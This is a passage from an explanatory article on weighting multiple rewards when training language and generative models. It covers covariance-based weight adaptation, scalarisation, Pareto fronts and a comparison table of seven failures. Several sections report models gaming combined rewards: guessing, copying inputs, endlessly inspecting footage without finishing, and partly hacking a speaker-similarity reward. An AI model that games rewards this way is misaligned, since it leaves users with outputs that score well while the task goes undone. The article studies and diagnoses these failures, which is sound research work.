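|---|---|---|---|---|
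| Short guess | 50% | 0 | 1 | +0.42 |
| Long, correct attempt | 25% | 1 | 0 | +0.73 |
| Long, wrong attempt | 25% | 0 | 0 | −1.58 |

If training could raise and lower these three kinds of output independently, correct attempts would gain the most and correctness would improve. But a model can't choose to make only the attempts that succeed. If it can choose only between guessing and attempting, training depends on the average for each choice. That average is +0.42 for guessing and −0.42 for attempting, so training favours guessing and correctness falls.

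The covariance between correctness and the total is +0.183 here, the sum of +0.289 from the difference between correct and wrong attempts and −0.106 from the difference between attempting and guessing. The law includes both parts, but only the second affects a model that can't tell in advance which attempts will succeed. In this example, guessing has a higher average total than attempting whenever attempts succeed less than 100% of the time, however often the model currently guesses. Li and colleagues' theory includes this limitation by giving each action a random outcome.

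Real language models fall in between. Reinforcing correct solutions can teach a model to solve more problems, so some of the positive part is real progress. Whether correctness rises or falls then depends on how quickly the model learns to solve problems compared with how quickly it learns to avoid trying. That would help explain why the same rewards harm one model and improve another.

### Weights that follow the covariance

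Lu and Jiang turned the law into a rule called Covariance Targeted Weight Adaptation, or CTWA, which the revised version of their paper calls COVER. For each prompt, it measures the covariance between a reward and the advantages of the sampled outputs. It then averages these over the batch and keeps a running average c̄. If c̄ is below a preset target c*, the rule updates the reward's weight:

new w = w × exp(k(c* − c̄))

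where k sets the speed of change. If c̄ has reached the target, the weight stays the same. No weight ever falls, but its share of the total can shrink as others grow.

The first experiments used three Qwen models with between 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on competition mathematics. The rewards were for accuracy, clarity and conciseness, and Lu and Jiang reported that CTWA balanced them better than the other methods. The revised paper gives less favourable results. These are for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base:

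| Training | Final accuracy | Fall from peak accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 505 |
| Equal fixed weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 113 |
| Lu and colleagues' earlier dynamic weighting | 0.361 | 0.135 | 112 |
| CTWA | 0.353 | 0.157 | 120 |

With these settings, CTWA did no better than fixed weights. It did better when its covariance target for accuracy was one the model never reached. At the highest target, accuracy ended with 74% of the weight and a score of 0.435, but answers grew to 189 tokens. A fixed weight of 74% might have done as well. On an instruction-following task, CTWA scored 0.714 for following the instructions, compared with 0.676 when Lu and Jiang fixed the weights at CTWA's averages. This is modest evidence that the timing of the weight changes helped.

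The limits of the covariance are clearer in two other tasks. In a programming task with rewards for passing tests and for conciseness, the pass rate had a positive covariance at every training step under fixed weights, yet it fell from 56.5% to 42.4% on test problems. With CTWA, it fell only to 47.5%. In summarisation, a score for covering the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054 under fixed weights even though its average covariance was positive, and with CTWA it ended at 0.053. This pattern would arise if a model could easily make its programs shorter but not easily make them correct. The covariances come from training problems, so poor transfer to test problems could also have contributed.

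The rule can also treat a reward that is already high as if it were neglected, because a reward has little covariance with the total once nearly every output earns it. In a chatbot experiment, harmlessness started at 0.999 and had almost no room to improve, so its covariance stayed near zero. CTWA kept raising its weight until it made up about 70% of the total weight.

The conciseness reward probably made the decline in accuracy worse. An answer earned it by being shorter than the average length of all training answers so far, so shorter answers kept lowering the limit for later ones. When Lu and Jiang trained on conciseness alone, answers shrank to about two tokens. The falling limit makes their experiments a harsher test than a fixed length limit would.

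Even so, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of method. On an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model, accuracy rose early and then fell by 0.10 to 0.16 under eight of the nine existing methods tested. The exception, PAMA, barely changed the model. But on the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.80 while answers shortened from about 1,900 tokens to 650. Lu and Jiang suggest that the outcome depends partly on how much probability a model already assigns to the best answer, but the other quantities in their theory take too much compute to calculate for models of this size.

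They also measured the angles between the rewards' gradients on three models and found almost no conflict. If those measurements are accurate, small steps on the weighted sum shouldn't have lowered accuracy on the training problems. This doesn't refute the two-gradient explanation, because gradient estimates for language models are noisy and real steps aren't infinitesimal, but it makes gradient conflict a poor warning signal for this kind of failure.

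### Compromises that no weights select

A positive covariance concerns only the next step. Where training ends up is a separate problem, even if training finds the best possible policy for any set of weights. Suppose a model can produce three outputs, with scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two rewards. If the weights add up to 1, the third output's weighted sum is always 0.4. At least one of the others has a weighted sum of 0.5 or more, so the compromise is never the best output, whatever the weights.

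The compromise lies where the Pareto front is concave (bends inwards), the case Vamplew and colleagues warned about. Whether this matters depends on whether the policy can mix its outputs. A policy that produces the first and second outputs equally often averages (0.5, 0.5). This beats the compromise on both rewards, so the compromise is no longer Pareto optimal on average.

The main defence of weighted sums applies when policies may choose at random. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that the achievable averages then form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no inward bends, so every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum for some set of positive weights. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that with K objectives, the best policy under any strictly increasing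 function of the averages can be a mixture of at most K deterministic policies.

The defence holds for averages, but users often see one output at a time. A translator that is accurate in half its sentences and readable in the other half averages (0.5, 0.5), but none of its sentences is both. For the compromise to score higher, the reward has to combine each output's two scores before averaging. Taking the minimum of the two scores gives the compromise 0.4 and the mixture 0, and multiplying them gives 0.16 and 0. Taking the minimum after averaging wouldn't help, because the mixture would get 0.5.

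Weights also give poor control over where training ends up. In the example, any weight on the first reward above 0.5 selects (1, 0), and any weight below 0.5 selects (0, 1). At exactly 0.5, the two outputs and all their mixtures tie, so the sum doesn't favour an even balance. Qiu and colleagues recommend Tchebycheff scalarisation instead, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable score on each reward. With equal weights, it selects the even mixture. But it still uses averages, so it would also select the mixture over the compromise.

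Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested both methods with 11 combinations of weights on a simulated submarine that must travel further to collect more valuable treasure. The best trade-offs between treasure and travel time form a concave front. The agents learned a separate value for each action in each position. In this environment and a second one, both methods tended to favour certain parts of the front and often lost good solutions that they had found earlier in training. All the methods reached a similar hypervolume on the submarine task, so a method can score well overall and still leave gaps in the range of trade-offs it offers.

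The proofs in favour of weighted sums also assume that training finds the best policy. In *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025) accept this assumption for tabular policies, which store a separate probability for every action in every situation. Neural networks use the same parameters in many situations, and Kim and colleagues argue that a weighted sum then tends to get stuck at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. They instead look for the smallest step that raises every objective by an amount proportional to its weight. In a two-objective example, this method reached the best trade-offs from every starting point, while the weighted sum did not. They found it most useful for two-legged robots, which can get stuck in behaviours such as falling over.

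Their proof that the method reaches an optimal policy also covers only the tabular case. For language models, Lu and Jiang's results give little reason to expect the same benefit. MGDA, one of the methods they tested, also avoids steps that lower any objective, but accuracy still declined. With GRPO, Tchebycheff scalarisation kept more accuracy than equal weights on two Qwen2.5 models, but the answers were longer and less clear. On the instruction-following task, the model trained with it collapsed to one-token responses, while equal fixed weights kept all three scores at about 0.7 or higher. A rule that is better in theory can therefore do worse than a plain sum when the model can't reach the solution that is best under that rule.

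### Seven failures side by side

The table compares seven training setups in which a fixed combination of rewards led to a shortcut.

| Task | Rewards | Shortcut | Likely main cause | What changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image editing | Making the edit, preserving the rest | Return the input | Copying earns full marks for preservation | Multiplying the scores |
| Video editing | Following the instruction, preserving the source, consistency over time | Reduce movement | No reward for motion | A reward model trained to recognise motion |
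| Translation | Accuracy, readability | Very easy text, sometimes in the wrong language | Readability varies more and misjudges other languages | Normalising each reward, or penalising the wrong language |
| Mathematics with a required format | Accuracy, format, length | Short, tidy, wrong answers | Two easy rewards for finishing in time | More weight on accuracy |
| Mathematics with a brevity reward | Correctness, brevity | Guess | Guessing reliably earns one reward | Rewarding brevity only in correct answers |
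| Film-trailer editing agent | Finished edit, useful steps | Keep inspecting footage | Steps earn reward without a finished edit | Removing the step reward partway through training |
| Images of a given subject | Likeness, following the prompt | Reproduce the reference picture | Copying earns a high likeness score | Penalising one-sided success and changing the weights by step |

In each case, the model could earn much of the reward without doing the whole task. With two pass-or-fail rewards, the covariance between them is j − bc, where j is again the share of outputs that earn both. If half the outputs are correct, half are short and 10% are both, the covariance is 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15. Rewarding brevity then lowers correctness, even if short, correct solutions exist that the model hasn't yet learned to write. Conflict in this sense depends on the model's current outputs as well as on the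 goals.

A gate deals with this by withholding the secondary reward from outputs that fail the main task. *What Broke & Why* gives a smooth version for a search agent:

R = F₁ + F₁ × sigmoid(F₁) × (secondary scores)

F₁ measures how well the answer matches the reference, from 0 to 1. The agent receives none of the secondary scores when F₁ is 0, 31% of them when it is 0.5 and 73% when it is 1. If those scores include a penalty for wasted searches, the gate also removes that penalty when the answer is completely wrong, so it gives the agent no reason to avoid wasting searches in those cases.

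When one reward is easier to earn than another, the model is more likely to take a shortcut because it can earn the easy reward almost every time. This difference in difficulty does no harm if the easy reward is compatible with the main task, as DeepSeek-R1's format reward was. The tight length limit for the mathematics models was not compatible with their main task.

Conflict and spread decide how much of that temptation reaches the update. For two rewards, the covariance formula gives a fall in the second when ρ is negative and

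w₁σ₁|ρ| > w₂σ₂

Translation is the clearest example of a failure caused by unequal reward spread. A fixed sum can also fail without unequal spread, as the subject-image generator and the mathematics models that learned to guess both did even with normalised rewards. Equalising the spreads fixes failures caused by spread but may not fix others.

When a brevity reward saturates early because nearly every answer is short, it has little influence on a plain sum, so the pressure to shorten answers should ease. Normalisation can restore that pressure. But by the time the reward saturates, the model may produce too few correct answers to recover, even if developers remove the brevity reward.

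### When the missing criterion has no score

Video editing differs from the other six cases because its sum lacked the reward it needed, one for motion. The covariance law still applies to motion, since the proof covers any bounded quantity, rewarded or not. But a criterion outside the sum has no positive term of its own to offset the effect of the others. With equal weights and spreads, a reward in a two-part sum should rise even if its correlation with the other is −0.9. If developers leave it out, a correlation of −0.1 with the remaining reward is enough for it to fall.

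Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, saw this in Korean speech synthesis. They used GRPO to train a model to produce speech that a recogniser could transcribe accurately, with a reward based on the character error rate and a related likelihood score. Neither measures prosody, the changes in pitch and the phrasing that make speech sound natural. A flat voice can be easy to transcribe, and the model's pitch varied less after training.

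Twenty-seven listeners compared pairs of recordings for naturalness. Shin and colleagues converted the votes into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players:

| Training | Character errors | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.90% | 1,150 |
| Transcription rewards | 2.20% | 754 |
| Transcription rewards + speaker similarity | 42.63% | 879 |
| Human preferences, second round | 3.60% | 1,190 |

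On the usual Elo scale, listeners would prefer the starting model to the one trained on transcription about 91% of the time. That is a large loss of naturalness for a 0.7 percentage point reduction in the character error rate.

Shin and colleagues then added a reward for resembling the target speaker's voice. Similarity improved, but the model often failed to stop speaking and its transcription errors rose sharply. They suspect the model partly hacked the reward. This is less certain because the reward combined its components in a weighted harmonic mean, which heavily penalises a low score on any of them. With their weights, an output with a transcription score of 0.2 and perfect scores otherwise would earn 0.33, but 0.60 under a weighted sum. Unstable training is at least as likely an explanation. In either case, the added reward still didn't measure prosody.

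Training on people's preferences helped. In each of three rounds, Shin and colleagues collected 200 pairs of recordings in which a person had chosen the better one, and trained the model to favour the chosen one using Direct Preference Optimization, which needs no separate reward model. All three resulting models sounded far more natural to listeners than the GRPO models. However, only the second round's model beat the starting model, and its 40-point lead could be chance because there were only 596 votes across nine systems.
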